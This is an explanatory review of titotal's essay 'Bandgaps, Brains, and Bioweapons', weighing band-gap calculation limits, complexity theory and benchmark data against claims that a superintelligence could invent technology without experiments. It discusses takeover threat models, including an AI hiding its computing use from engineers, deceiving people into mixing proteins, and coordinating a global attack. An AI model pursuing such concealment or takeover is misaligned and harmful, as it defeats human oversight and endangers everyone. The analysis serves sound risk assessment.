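# titotal's "Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons": can a superintelligence invent by calculation alone?

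## The essay's argument and the mathematics behind it

"Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons" is an essay about what computers can and cannot work out from the laws of physics, and what that implies for the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its author, who writes under the name titotal, posted it on 26 May 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a web forum for discussion of rationality and AI risk. A few months later, in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) reported working as a computational physicist and running nanoscale simulations day to day. titotal has continued to write sceptically about AI forecasts, including a June 2025 critique of the timeline models in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

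The essay disputes an idea common in writing about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The idea is that such an AI could use the known laws of physics to design a new technology by thought alone, and that the technology would work the first time anyone built it. Some scenarios of a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to overwhelming power within days, weeks or months, depend on this. In one sketched by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build, in stages, deadly nanomachines.

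titotal does not dispute that the AI would know the physics. It could read all the practically useful laws on Wikipedia. The trouble lies in using them, and the argument runs in six steps:

1. Any real AI has finite computing time. One that plots a takeover has less, because it must also stay hidden: engineers might investigate a model that ran slowly because it spent half its computing on proteins.
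2. To finish a physics calculation in finite time one has to approximate, and approximation usually costs accuracy. No known method guarantees a band gap (explained below) to within 1% for an arbitrary material.
3. Physics problems differ in difficulty by many orders of magnitude, so an AI that mastered band gaps could still fail at the next property it needed.
4. Often the AI would also lack facts about the particular object in front of it, as when it tries to guess a stranger's password.
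5. Many proposed takeover plans may therefore be impossible without extensive experiments.
6. Experiments take time, go wrong and attract notice, and each of these improves the odds of stopping the AI.

titotal's word for a step that fails this test is "incomputable". In computer science that word describes problems that no program can solve however long it runs. titotal means something looser, namely that nobody could carry out the step on the first few tries with almost no experimentation. "Intractable" is the better word for the calculations themselves: not solvable to the needed accuracy with the time and computers available.

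### Counting the wave function

Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which cluster into bands. In many materials, a range of forbidden energies separates the highest filled band from the lowest empty one, and the width of that range is the band gap. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap to within 1%, given only the crystal structure and chemical make-up of a material that nobody has seen before.

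In principle one equation settles the matter, the time-independent Schrödinger equation, HΨ = EΨ. Here E is the energy and Ψ is the wave function, the full quantum description of all the electrons together. H adds up the contributions to the energy. For N electrons, in suitable units, it reads

H = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² + Σ V(rᵢ) + Σ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

with the last sum running over every pair of electrons. The first term is the energy of motion and the second the pull of the nuclei. Without the third, one could treat each electron separately. Because of it, Ψ has to assign a value to every joint arrangement of all the electrons at once.

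Suppose a computer divides space into K points along each of three dimensions. One electron then has K^3 possible places, two electrons have K^3 × K^3 possible arrangements, and N electrons have K^(3N). Sodium chloride has 28 electrons per pair of atoms (11 from sodium, 17 from chlorine), so even a crude grid with K = 10 needs 10^84 numbers for storage alone, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This count is too high because electrons are identical, so swapping two of them doesn't create a new arrangement. Dividing by the 28! possible orderings leaves about 10^54, which still exceeds the number of atoms in the Earth.

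In the second example, titotal mistakenly gives the unit cell of titanium dioxide 1,000 electrons and arrives at 10^3000 numbers. The cell of rutile, the common form of the mineral, has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with 8 each, which makes 76 electrons and 10^228 numbers. The error does not affect the argument.

### What the approximations cost

Physicists get round the count by not storing Ψ at all. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard shortcut in materials calculation, works with the density of electrons, which is a single number at each point in space. For salt on the same crude grid that means 1,000 numbers in place of 10^84. A theorem of the 1960s guarantees that this loses nothing as far as the lowest energy goes:

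E₀ = min over densities n of { energy of n in the field of the nuclei + F[n] }

The functional F takes an electron density and returns the energy of the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion. It is the same for every material, but nobody has a usable exact formula for it, so calculations have to approximate it.

The simplest choice is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas with the same density as at that point. It is fast but gets band gaps badly wrong. GW, the method titotal compares it with, takes more computation. It corrects the energy needed to add or remove an electron by calculating how the other electrons rearrange in response. G describes how the added electron (or the hole left by a removed one) travels, and W is the electrical repulsion between electrons, weakened by that rearrangement. GW predicts band gaps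 much more accurately than LDA, though it is also an approximation.

To show how long the calculations take, titotal assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine, and that computing time grows as N^3 for LDA and N^4 for GW, where N is the number of electrons.

| Electrons | LDA (N^3) | GW (N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 1.9 years |
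| 10,000 | about 1.9 years | about 19,000 years |

The GW column assumes, as titotal acknowledges, that both methods have the same prefactor, the constant that multiplies N^3 or N^4. This assumption is more arbitrary than it looks, because its effect depends on what N counts. With N as the number of electrons, GW takes 100 times as much computing time as LDA in the first row. If N counted atoms, of which such a cell has about ten, GW would take only ten times as much. Only the growth down each column is unaffected by this choice, and titotal uses that growth to show that polynomial scaling, too, can make a calculation infeasible.

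The exponent can also be challenged, because versions of GW that need less computation existed years before the essay. *Cubic scaling GW* (2016) describes a method in which computation grows roughly as N^3. It handled 54 silicon atoms in about 12 minutes on 64 cores. Those atoms have 216 valence electrons, for which titotal's formula predicts about 36 hours on twice as many cores. Such methods follow electrons in real space and in time, which avoids some of the slowest sums, and several also use the fact that distant parts of a material barely affect one another. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (2021) reports measured scaling of about N^2.1 on ribbons of graphene, although the cubic steps dominate again for very large systems. In a comparison on similar ribbons, *The GW compendium* (2019) reports that an N^4 algorithm can handle fewer than 500 atoms and a low-scaling one more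 than 1,600.

Another variant replaces full sums with averages over random samples. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, used it on silicon clusters of up to 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons, with solution times on the order of minutes. By titotal's formula, the largest cluster would take close to three million years. Their code spreads the work over many graphics processors, but no plausible difference in hardware accounts for a gap that large.

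So the bottom right cell of the table no longer describes what GW can do, and arguably did not in 2023. N^4 scaling remains a problem in practice, though. According to the *Roadmap on Advancements of the FHI-aims Software Package* (2025), it still limited that widely used code to fairly small systems when calculating periodic crystals, and *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (2026) still treats N^4 with a large prefactor as the conventional case. Making a GW calculation faster also does not bring its answer closer to the true gap. The ±0.03 electronvolts that Thomas and colleagues quote is the random noise in their estimate of the GW value, and even that noise exceeds 1% for a gap of about one electronvolt.

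### Is there a hard limit?

titotal anticipates the reply that a superintelligence would simply find better approximations, and answers that there is "a hard, mathematical limit" to the accuracy anyone can reach in finite time. In a trivial sense this must be right, since a finite computer performs finitely many operations. But the essay contains no derivation of where the limit lies, and titotal concedes a little later that the limits of the problem are still unknown. The count of K^(3N) rules out one procedure, which is to write down the exact wave function on a grid. It says nothing about procedures that never write it down, and DFT is one of those.

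An actual theorem has to come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and BQP is the same for a quantum computer. NP contains the problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, and it includes problems that even quantum computers probably can't solve in polynomial time.

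Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that the exact functional F is QMA-hard to compute. They started with a lattice of quantum spins whose lowest energy was already known to be QMA-hard to find. In several steps, they reduced this problem to finding the lowest energy of electrons hopping on a square grid with a magnetic field at each site (the Hubbard model), then showed that real electrons in a suitably chosen potential behave in the same way. With an efficient way to compute F, one could find the lowest energy of that system by an easy minimisation and so solve every problem in QMA efficiently, which hardly anyone in the field believes is possible.

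This barrier would bind a superintelligence too, but it does not directly apply to the band gap of a crystal. The hard cases need a separately chosen magnetic field at every site, because the pattern of fields encodes the hard problem, and ordinary materials contain no such pattern. The theorem also concerns an accuracy that tightens as the number of electrons grows, whereas titotal's 1% is fixed. Schuch and Verstraete themselves note that in practice "much lower (e.g. constant) accuracies will typically suffice". *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) still left open whether F remains hard for the densities that real electronic ground states produce.

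Worst-case hardness also predicts little about daily work. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013), in *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, showed that DFT remains NP-complete in the worst case (as hard as anything in NP) even with an approximate functional in place of the exact one. Schuch and Verstraete had already proved the same of the Hartree-Fock method, an older approximation that chemists still use widely. Computational chemists do useful calculations despite these results.

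### The objection from worst cases

A month after the essay appeared, the LessWrong writer Max H turned this gap into a general objection in *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023). Max H quotes titotal's sentence that if one step of a plan is incomputable then the whole plan is, and calls such claims misleading, or at least missing a step. Hardness results mostly concern fully general methods, which must handle every instance of a problem as instances grow without limit, but an engineer faces only one instance. The engineer may be able to exploit a regularity in it, find a heuristic that happens to work on it, or redesign the product to avoid the problem. Max H suspects that complexity theory would be mostly irrelevant to any precise version of the essay's claim.

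This seems correct as a point about theorems, and titotal partly makes it too, noting that nobody can efficiently find the exact shortest route through a large network of cities, but that it is easy to guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. The better evidence comes from chemistry. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* that although exact classical methods have exponential cost, the approximate methods chemists use often reach a given accuracy at polynomial cost. For chain-like hydrocarbons, one such method (local coupled cluster) took time roughly proportional to the length of the molecule, and its error per carbon atom, compared with measured heats of formation, stayed constant.

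A more striking case, from January 2026, concerns the FeMo-cofactor, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Many researchers had thought it was beyond classical computers. The standard model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, and an exact description would need around 10^35 terms. Earlier attempts with a leading method had left an error of about 63 kilocalories per mole, while chemists want about 1. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reduced the estimated uncertainty to about that level on classical computers. They noticed that the cluster has many competing states, each fairly simple, so the main task was to rank them. They ran hundreds of less demanding calculations to discard most candidates, then used the most computationally demanding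 methods on the few that were left.

That trick did not come from an experiment, and the equation had not changed. It is the kind of advance one would expect a superintelligence to make more often than people do. A reader of the essay had pressed titotal on this in 2023, asking whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work.

Even so, much of titotal's case survives. Zhai and colleagues used extrapolation to reach their final accuracy (their best strict upper bound is almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate), and their model leaves out most of the protein and the motion of its atoms. They also study more realistic versions, but don't claim the same precision for them. Lee and colleagues are optimistic about heuristics but still list strongly correlated materials as a challenge, because the electrons in these materials influence one another too strongly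 for the usual shortcuts to work.

A calculation can also be wrong without any sign of it. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) rechecked published energies for models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. Two were too high by at least 22 and 32 thousandths of a hartree, the atomic unit of energy, while chemical accuracy allows an error of only 1.6 thousandths. The original method can settle on the wrong state while passing strict convergence tests, and it did so here on fairly small models where chemists expected it to be reliable. In the other side's favor, a second calculation exposed the errors without laboratory work.

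A designer can avoid a material that is hard to simulate only if some easier material does the same job, and no theorem guarantees that one exists. In a comment under Max H's post, a defender of the objection granted that even a superintelligence may well need some trial and error to develop nanotechnology, but expected the experiments to be quick or cheap. That concession gives up the strict one-shot claim, that a superintelligence could produce a working design with almost no experiments beforehand, which was titotal's main target. Neither side has a proof about any particular technology. titotal puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a plan is feasible, which is reasonable for a detailed plan with many steps but less reasonable for the bare claim that some workable plan exists.

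### Quantum computers

titotal took one possible escape more seriously than the rest. A quantum computer stores quantum states directly, so the K^(3N) count does not apply to it in the same way. In the essay titotal writes that quantum computing "actually might work" for some problems in chemistry, then adds that it speeds up only certain algorithms, that polynomial problems can still take too long, and that nothing useful would come of it for many years.

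The supporting example needs correcting. titotal says that Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of large numbers on a quantum computer, takes a problem "from NP to P". But P is the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently. Shor's algorithm shows that factoring is in BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently with a small chance of error. Factoring is still in NP, and nobody knows whether it is also in P.

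Lee and colleagues concluded that evidence that quantum computers offer an exponential advantage in chemistry "has yet to be found". The main quantum method, phase estimation, requires a starting state that already resembles the answer. If the squared overlap between the two is S^2, the computer must repeat the procedure about 1/S^2 times. In iron-sulphur clusters, the overlap of the best simple starting state shrinks exponentially as metal atoms are added, and for the FeMo-cofactor S^2 is only about 10^-7. A classical method can prepare a better starting state, but a method good enough to do that may be good enough to find the energy by itself. On this view, quantum computers may still offer a smaller advantage, which could matter a great deal in practice.

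Recent estimates support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, Harper and Ryabinkin wrote in *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* that nobody had yet validated a quantum-native method at a commercially relevant scale. They ran an algorithm meant for quantum hardware on ordinary processors, and found that these could handle calculations on their iridium and platinum compounds up to a size of about 200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory). Koh and colleagues compared the cost of quantum and classical computing for seven hard molecular models. They project that a future quantum computer with some 16 million physical qubits would need about a day and a half for the FeMo-cofactor model. This would cost roughly 230,000 dollars at 7,000 dollars an hour, a rate they regard as optimistic. Classical machines remained cheaper for six of the seven models, and for the FeMo-cofactor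 the result depended on which classical method they used and how they extrapolated its cost.

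## How well calculations match measurements

titotal's evidence that nobody can calculate every band gap to within 1% is a pair of graphs from 2006. Van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*, compared calculated with measured gaps for a range of fairly simple semiconductors and insulators. As titotal reads the graphs, LDA is often wrong by a factor of two or more. A fast, single-pass version of GW, which corrects the LDA answer once, does much better but still misses by 20% or more in places. The full, self-consistent version repeats the correction until the answer stops changing. It is off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond.

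The paper plots most of these gaps without giving numbers, but the values in its text are consistent with titotal's account, and some have larger errors. Gallium arsenide has a measured gap of 1.52 electronvolts (eV). LDA gives 0.21 eV, single-pass GW 1.29 and self-consistent GW 1.77, so self-consistent GW is 16% too high and no more accurate than the faster single-pass method. For titanium dioxide, which the essay mentions as a useful material, self-consistent GW gives 3.78 eV against a measured value of about 3.1, an error of 22%. Van Schilfgaarde and colleagues stress, however, that the errors are systematic. Self-consistent GW tends to make gaps too large because it leaves out the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. Since theorists know the direction and cause of this error, they can work on correcting it.

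Diamond is a special case because most of the 8% error titotal gives for it comes from atomic vibration, which the 2006 calculations left out. Atoms in a crystal vibrate even at absolute zero, and the vibration narrows the gap. Diamond's gap is 5.5 eV, so an 8% error is about 0.44 eV. Van Schilfgaarde and colleagues put the effect of vibration at about 0.3 eV, or two thirds of that error. *Electron correlation in semiconductors and insulators via symbolic regression* (2026) cites a larger value of 0.36 eV, which comes from comparing diamonds made of different carbon isotopes (heavier atoms vibrate less), and calculates 0.35 eV at the GW level. On the 2026 paper's figures, vibration accounts for about four fifths of the error, and physicists can now compute it.

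### A larger benchmark

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, ran a much bigger test. They compared four versions of GW with two of the best DFT functionals on an existing list of 472 non-magnetic materials with measured gaps. One of these functionals, mBJ, works well partly because its designers fitted it to measured band gaps. The other, HSE06, is a hybrid, which means it mixes in a more compute-intensive ingredient from wave-function methods.

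GW took too much computation to run on the whole list, so for the three more advanced versions Großmann and colleagues kept only the 171 crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. The most accurate version, which adds the missing attraction between electron and hole, finished on 101 of them. Most of the other calculations ran out of memory or computing time, although the project used several million processor hours. The last column of the table covers the 94 materials for which every method produced a result.

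| Method | Materials completed | Average error on 94 shared materials |
|---|---|---|
| mBJ (DFT) | 471 | 0.58 eV |
| HSE06 (DFT) | 472 | 0.82 eV |
| Single-pass GW, simplified | 286 | 0.46 eV |
| Single-pass GW, more exact | 156 | 0.31 eV |
| Self-consistent GW | 154 | 0.60 eV |
| Self-consistent GW with electron-hole attraction | 101 | 0.30 eV |

An error of 0.3 eV matters in practice because it is the difference between a blue LED, with a gap of 2.7 eV, and a green one, with a gap of 2.4 eV. An error of 1% would shift the blue LED's wavelength by only about five nanometres, and titotal does not argue that any particular technology needs that much precision.

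The best method's average percentage error is 30%. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a small error on a narrow gap is a large percentage. Lead telluride has a measured gap of 0.19 eV and a calculated one of 0.34 eV, so an error of 0.15 eV counts as 79%. Großmann and colleagues advise against using percentages for this reason. But the best method also misses wider gaps by far more than 1%. It gives 2.84 eV for copper chloride, which has a measured gap of 3.4 eV. The numerical settings alone allowed an error of up to 0.1 eV in the advanced versions, whereas titotal's 1% standard allows only 0.02 eV on a 2 eV gap. Calculations therefore still can't predict the gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%.

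The worst failures are copper sulphide and copper selenide, for which self-consistent GW gives no gap at all, while experiments give more than 1 eV. The calculation assumes perfectly ordered crystals, but real samples are disordered. Good agreement can also be luck. For diamond, the best method gives 5.64 eV, which appears very close to the measured value even though the calculation leaves out atomic vibrations. Großmann and colleagues explain that another error of nearly the same size, in the opposite direction, offsets this omission.

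Some of the big misses turned out to be errors in the experimental values. The list gave beryllium selenide a gap of 5.5 eV, but the best calculation found 3.98 eV and an X-ray study had measured 3.8 ± 0.2 eV. The 5.5 eV figure apparently belonged to a different transition in the same crystal. For scandium nitride, the calculation gave 1.29 eV and older experiments about 0.9 eV, but a newer experiment, presumably on a cleaner sample, found 1.1 ± 0.1 eV. This counts somewhat against titotal, because a method that can expose a bad measurement can also replace some good ones. Measurement error also makes the 1% standard hard to apply. The measured gap of scandium nitride is too uncertain for anyone to tell whether a calculation is right to 1%.

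### The AlphaFold objection

A commenter on LessWrong offered protein folding as a counterexample. Predicting how a protein folds had also looked intractable, and hand-built approximate models were not very accurate. Then AlphaFold, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on measured protein structures, did far better than any of them. The commenter concluded that clever approximations to quantum problems probably have a lot of room to improve too.

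titotal replied that AlphaFold only showed that the limit for protein folding was higher than people had thought. Two problems from different fields need not be equally hard. titotal added that AlphaFold's accuracy was more like 90% than 99.9%, and guessed that folding had been an easier target because researchers were working from rules of thumb, whereas physicists already knew the exact equation for electrons.

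Other commenters supported titotal. One noted that a folding simulation can often treat a protein classically, as atoms joined by springs, while a band gap is entirely quantum-mechanical. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it might do worse on synthetic proteins. Another commenter suggested that natural selection had kept the proteins that fold easily, and that AlphaFold had learned these special cases without solving the general problem.

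The point about evolution is weaker than it looks, because an inventor only has to predict the protein it decides to make, and it can pick a design that the network handles well. Protein designers already work this way, and have used AlphaFold and similar networks to create proteins with no natural relatives, some of which attach to their intended targets when a laboratory makes them. Designers usually test a batch of candidates because some fail. titotal's criterion for whether a step is computable allows "the first few tries", so a small batch might meet it, at least for a task as simple as attaching to a target.

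Whether the same approach can work for band gaps depends partly on the data. AlphaFold's makers had well over a hundred thousand measured structures. For *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,705 measured band gaps with matching crystal structures and trained several kinds of model on them. The average relative error was between 24% and 30% on materials held back at random. It rose when a whole family of materials was left out of the training data, and silicides and antimonides were generally the hardest to predict. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Großmann and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues excluded gaps below 0.5 eV, where relative errors grow fastest.

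They also tried training the models first on about 60,000 gaps from DFT. This helped a great deal when measured data were scarce, but it made predictions worse for silicides and antimonides, possibly because DFT is especially inaccurate there and the models had learned its errors. *RS-CIDER* (2026) describes a learned functional with a similar limit. It imitates HSE06 with less computation and matches its gaps to about 0.2 eV on average across 17 solids, but HSE06 itself underestimates the widest gaps, including that of calcium oxide. Both results fit titotal's remark that a model trained on DFT is limited by DFT's accuracy.

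### Learned functionals and wave functions

One way past that limit is to train on calculations more accurate than DFT. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with DM21, a functional learned by a neural network. titotal uses DM21 as a cautionary tale in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, a report on a conference of about 250 researchers who develop electronic structure methods. The post apparently dates from early 2025, since titotal writes that chatbots had become prominent two years before.

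A DFT calculation starts from a guess at the electron density and adjusts it until it stops changing. Other researchers tried DM21 on a wider set of compounds, and in about 30% of cases the density never settled, so the calculation gave no answer. The test cases were molecules containing transition metals, though titotal calls them materials. Where the density did settle, DM21 was about as accurate as a popular hybrid functional and sometimes better, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). *Position* (2026) adds that for small molecules DM21 can be slower than one of the high-accuracy methods that functionals are supposed to save people from using. As *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022) points out, DeepMind had trained and tested DM21 only on molecules, so these results are little evidence either way about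 band gaps in crystals.

A colleague of titotal's doubted that later versions would fix the problem. He argued that ordinary functionals are smooth, and that a learned one brings back jagged edges that make the lowest energy hard to find. Microsoft's researchers have since made a good deal of progress. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, introduced Skala, a learned functional with only about 385,000 parameters. They trained it first on fixed densities from an older functional, then more briefly on densities that Skala itself had produced, as happens in real use. They report that it behaves slightly less smoothly than ordinary functionals, though within acceptable limits.

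On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, its current version has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for the best hybrid in the comparison. For larger molecules, it needs about as much computation as a much simpler functional. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, the error is 0.92 kilocalories per mole on the 183 cases that resemble its training data, within the 1 kilocalorie per mole that chemists want. Including 17 harder cases raises the error to 1.23.

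Skala is relevant to titotal's argument mainly because of the source of its training data. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from computationally demanding wave-function calculations, and its accuracy improved as they added more varied data. An AI with enough computing power could produce such data without a laboratory. So far, though, this approach has worked only for molecules. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* reports that chemists can now use Skala in CP2K, a widely used simulation program, but a press release in The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft’s Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations* lists solids and liquids as future work. The wave-function methods are much harder to apply to crystals, so that training data will be harder to get.

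Some groups use a neural network to represent the wave function itself, without a functional. The network computes Ψ from a compact rule instead of storing K^(3N) numbers on a grid. Training adjusts the rule to lower the energy, so it needs no outside data. titotal describes the method as useful for some properties that DFT handles badly, but limited to about 50 atoms.

### New crystals and faster simulations

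The other well-known setback in titotal's report concerns new materials. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, trained a network on DFT results to recognise stable crystals, used it to propose new ones, and checked the proposals with more DFT. A crystal counts as stable here if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. The project produced 2.2 million candidates.

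Nobody knows how many of the crystals GNoME predicted could be made. The calculations used a form of DFT that needs relatively little computation and ignored temperature, and a chemist still has to find out how to synthesise a crystal once its structure is known. DeepMind's main check was that 736 of the predicted crystals matched experimentally known structures in a database it had not used for training. titotal points out that this database holds about 300,000 entries and gains about 12,000 a year, so GNoME had found only a small part of what chemists can make.

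Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory claimed that A-Lab, their automated laboratory, had synthesised 43 new materials. titotal mistakenly attributes A-Lab to Google. Another team re-examined the results and concluded that none of the 43 was new, because A-Lab had misidentified most of them and chemists already knew the rest. The dispute was therefore as much about experiments as about calculations, because the robots could mix and heat powders but the software was poor at identifying the product.

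Machine-learned force fields have done much better. A simulation of moving atoms needs the force on every atom at every step, and computing these forces with DFT limits simulations to small systems and short times. A force field is trained on a set of quantum calculations and then predicts the forces with a tiny fraction of the computation. According to a review that titotal quotes, a couple of hundred reference calculations are now enough to simulate a molecule such as aspirin at the accuracy of coupled cluster, a very demanding wave-function method, and some studies that once needed a supercomputer now run on a laptop. Three professors on a panel at the conference named force fields as a promising use of AI.

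titotal's essay had described this kind of work as gaining speed but not accuracy. That is right about the individual forces, which can be no better than the calculations behind them. But someone who can afford coupled cluster only for a few hundred arrangements can now simulate millions, and the long simulation is more accurate than any they could have run before.

### Why rough answers are useful

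titotal explains that companies pay for these calculations, despite errors of this size, because they are useful for screening. An engineer might want a solar-cell material with a gap near 1.4 eV and have 10,000 candidates, many of which nobody has ever made. A fast method that is usually right to within 0.5 eV lets the engineer discard every candidate with a calculated gap below 0.9 eV or above 1.9 eV. Slower, more accurate methods then narrow the list in stages until a handful are left to test in the laboratory. titotal thinks AI could be quite useful in the early rounds and sees GNoME as a good start.

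Errors in screening are tolerable because an experiment comes at the end, so a wrong candidate leads to just one failed synthesis. An AI working without experiments would lose this check, and in a plan with several steps an early mistake would spoil the later ones. It could still favour designs that work over a wide range of bandgaps, or well-studied materials whose bandgaps it can look up. The benchmark results therefore count most against plans that depend on the exact properties of materials nobody has made before.

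### Agents and theorems

The conference report's discussion of AI agents, programs in which a language model acts as well as writes, has aged worst. titotal called agents largely untested and argued that free software called AiiDA could already run thousands of calculations automatically, yet most researchers didn't bother with it, so an agent that did the same less reliably would change little. Agents have since become much more capable. They write, run and correct their own code, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AiiDA carries out a workflow someone else designed, while an agent can also choose the next calculation and look for signs that the last one went wrong. titotal had described spotting such errors as a researcher's real value.

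Rapid progress has also made more recent judgements outdated. In February 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues still wrote in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* that language models lacked long-horizon reasoning. Their other main complaint was that results from real experiments rarely feed back into model training, which better coding does not fix.

AI has also solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. titotal's case rests partly on the failure of generations of able physicists to find a fast method that gets every band gap right. The AI results make that failure weaker evidence that nobody will find one. But they do not show that such a method exists, and none of them concerns the accuracy of calculations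 on real materials.

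## The nanotechnology plan and the laboratory record

titotal's essay goes on to apply the argument to Yudkowsky's plan with the mail-order proteins, which comes from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). The AI persuades someone who suspects nothing to mix the proteins, and they assemble into a simple nanofactory, a machine that builds other machines molecule by molecule. This builds more capable machines, which spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls the plan a "lower bound" because he thinks a superintelligence could do at least this well, and might find something better.

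### titotal's five guesses

titotal breaks the plan into five steps and guesses whether each would pass the first-few-tries test.

| Step | titotal's guess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade people to help without raising suspicion | Easy, though some risk remains | AI can already pass for human in short exchanges |
| Design proteins that form a working nanofactory | Unlikely | The proteins must respond to signals and forces as well as fold, which brings back the hard quantum calculations |
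| Have it build a second, better factory | Not without mistakes, but titotal grants the step | Mistakes here cost little |
| Have the second factory make a weapon that works on everybody | Probably not | Human bodies and surroundings vary too much |
| Coordinate the attack across the planet | Probably not | Conditions vary too much, and people would notice a failed attempt |

titotal puts the chance that at least one step fails this test above 99%. There is no calculation behind the figure, and titotal calls the entries guesses and disclaims any expertise in bioweapons.

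The 99% is less extreme than it sounds. If the AI had a one in five chance of succeeding at each of the three doubtful steps, and the steps were independent, it would succeed at all three less than 1% of the time. Independence is the weakest assumption here, because an AI that could design a working nanofactory on the first try would have far better ways of modelling matter than anyone has now, and these would presumably help with the later steps too.

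If a step failed, the AI would only have to experiment. The guesses also count against only this plan. titotal says that the estimate does not rule out world domination, expects a real AI to choose a different plan, and suggests that people study the more promising ones.

### Drexler's factories and a simulated tool

The engineer Eric Drexler made the technical case for nanofactories in *Nanosystems* (1992), which proposed factories with gears, belts and arms a few nanometres across. They would use mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there, whereas in ordinary chemistry the ingredients collide at random. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a fragment reactive enough to bond to the tool would not reliably come off it, a problem he called "sticky fingers". Drexler replied that a well-designed tool and a controlled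 path would determine which bond broke.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle took up the idea in 2000 and later organised the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group with 25 participants in four countries by 2010. It planned to build with "diamondoid" materials. Most chemists use this word for small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, of which adamantane is the simplest. The Nanofactory Collaboration also uses it for almost any stiff, densely bonded solid, even sapphire. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines in his scenario, and titotal found no use of it before a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky.

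The group planned to make single bonds mechanically on diamond, then assemble complex structures under computer control, then run many assembly lines at once, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. According to titotal, the group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly all of its work was theoretical. In September 2007 it completed a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools. titotal illustrates the approach with an earlier paper on a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is made of adamantane cages, with germanium or silicon atoms at the two corners that hold the carbon pair. These atoms bind carbon less tightly than another carbon atom would, so the tool should release the pair more easily.

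DFT calculations gave the energy at each point of the movement. When the carbon pair bonds to the surface, the energy falls by about 3 eV, so this part should happen readily. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the carbon behind requires overcoming a barrier of about 5 eV, which a machine can do by pulling. But pulling the carbon back off the surface takes less energy than leaving it there, which is an example of Smalley's sticky finger problem. In simulations of the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. The calculations also predicted that two tools would fuse if their carbon pairs met, and that a tool could spoil itself by pulling hydrogen off a neighbour.

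A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool placed the carbon every time. titotal thought it odd that the atoms would always end up in the state with higher energy, but did not claim to know the method well enough to judge. A commenter suggested that the outcome depends on free energy, which also reflects how freely the atoms can vibrate, so a state with higher energy can have lower free energy. The two simulations of the same simple movement had produced nearly opposite results, and only an experiment could show which was right.

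### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He came to the project as a critic. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of Drexler's ideas, he had called even the most basic of these reactions "practically near-impossible", partly because he could not see how one tool would find another. His experiments began in 2008 with about $3 million in funding over five years.

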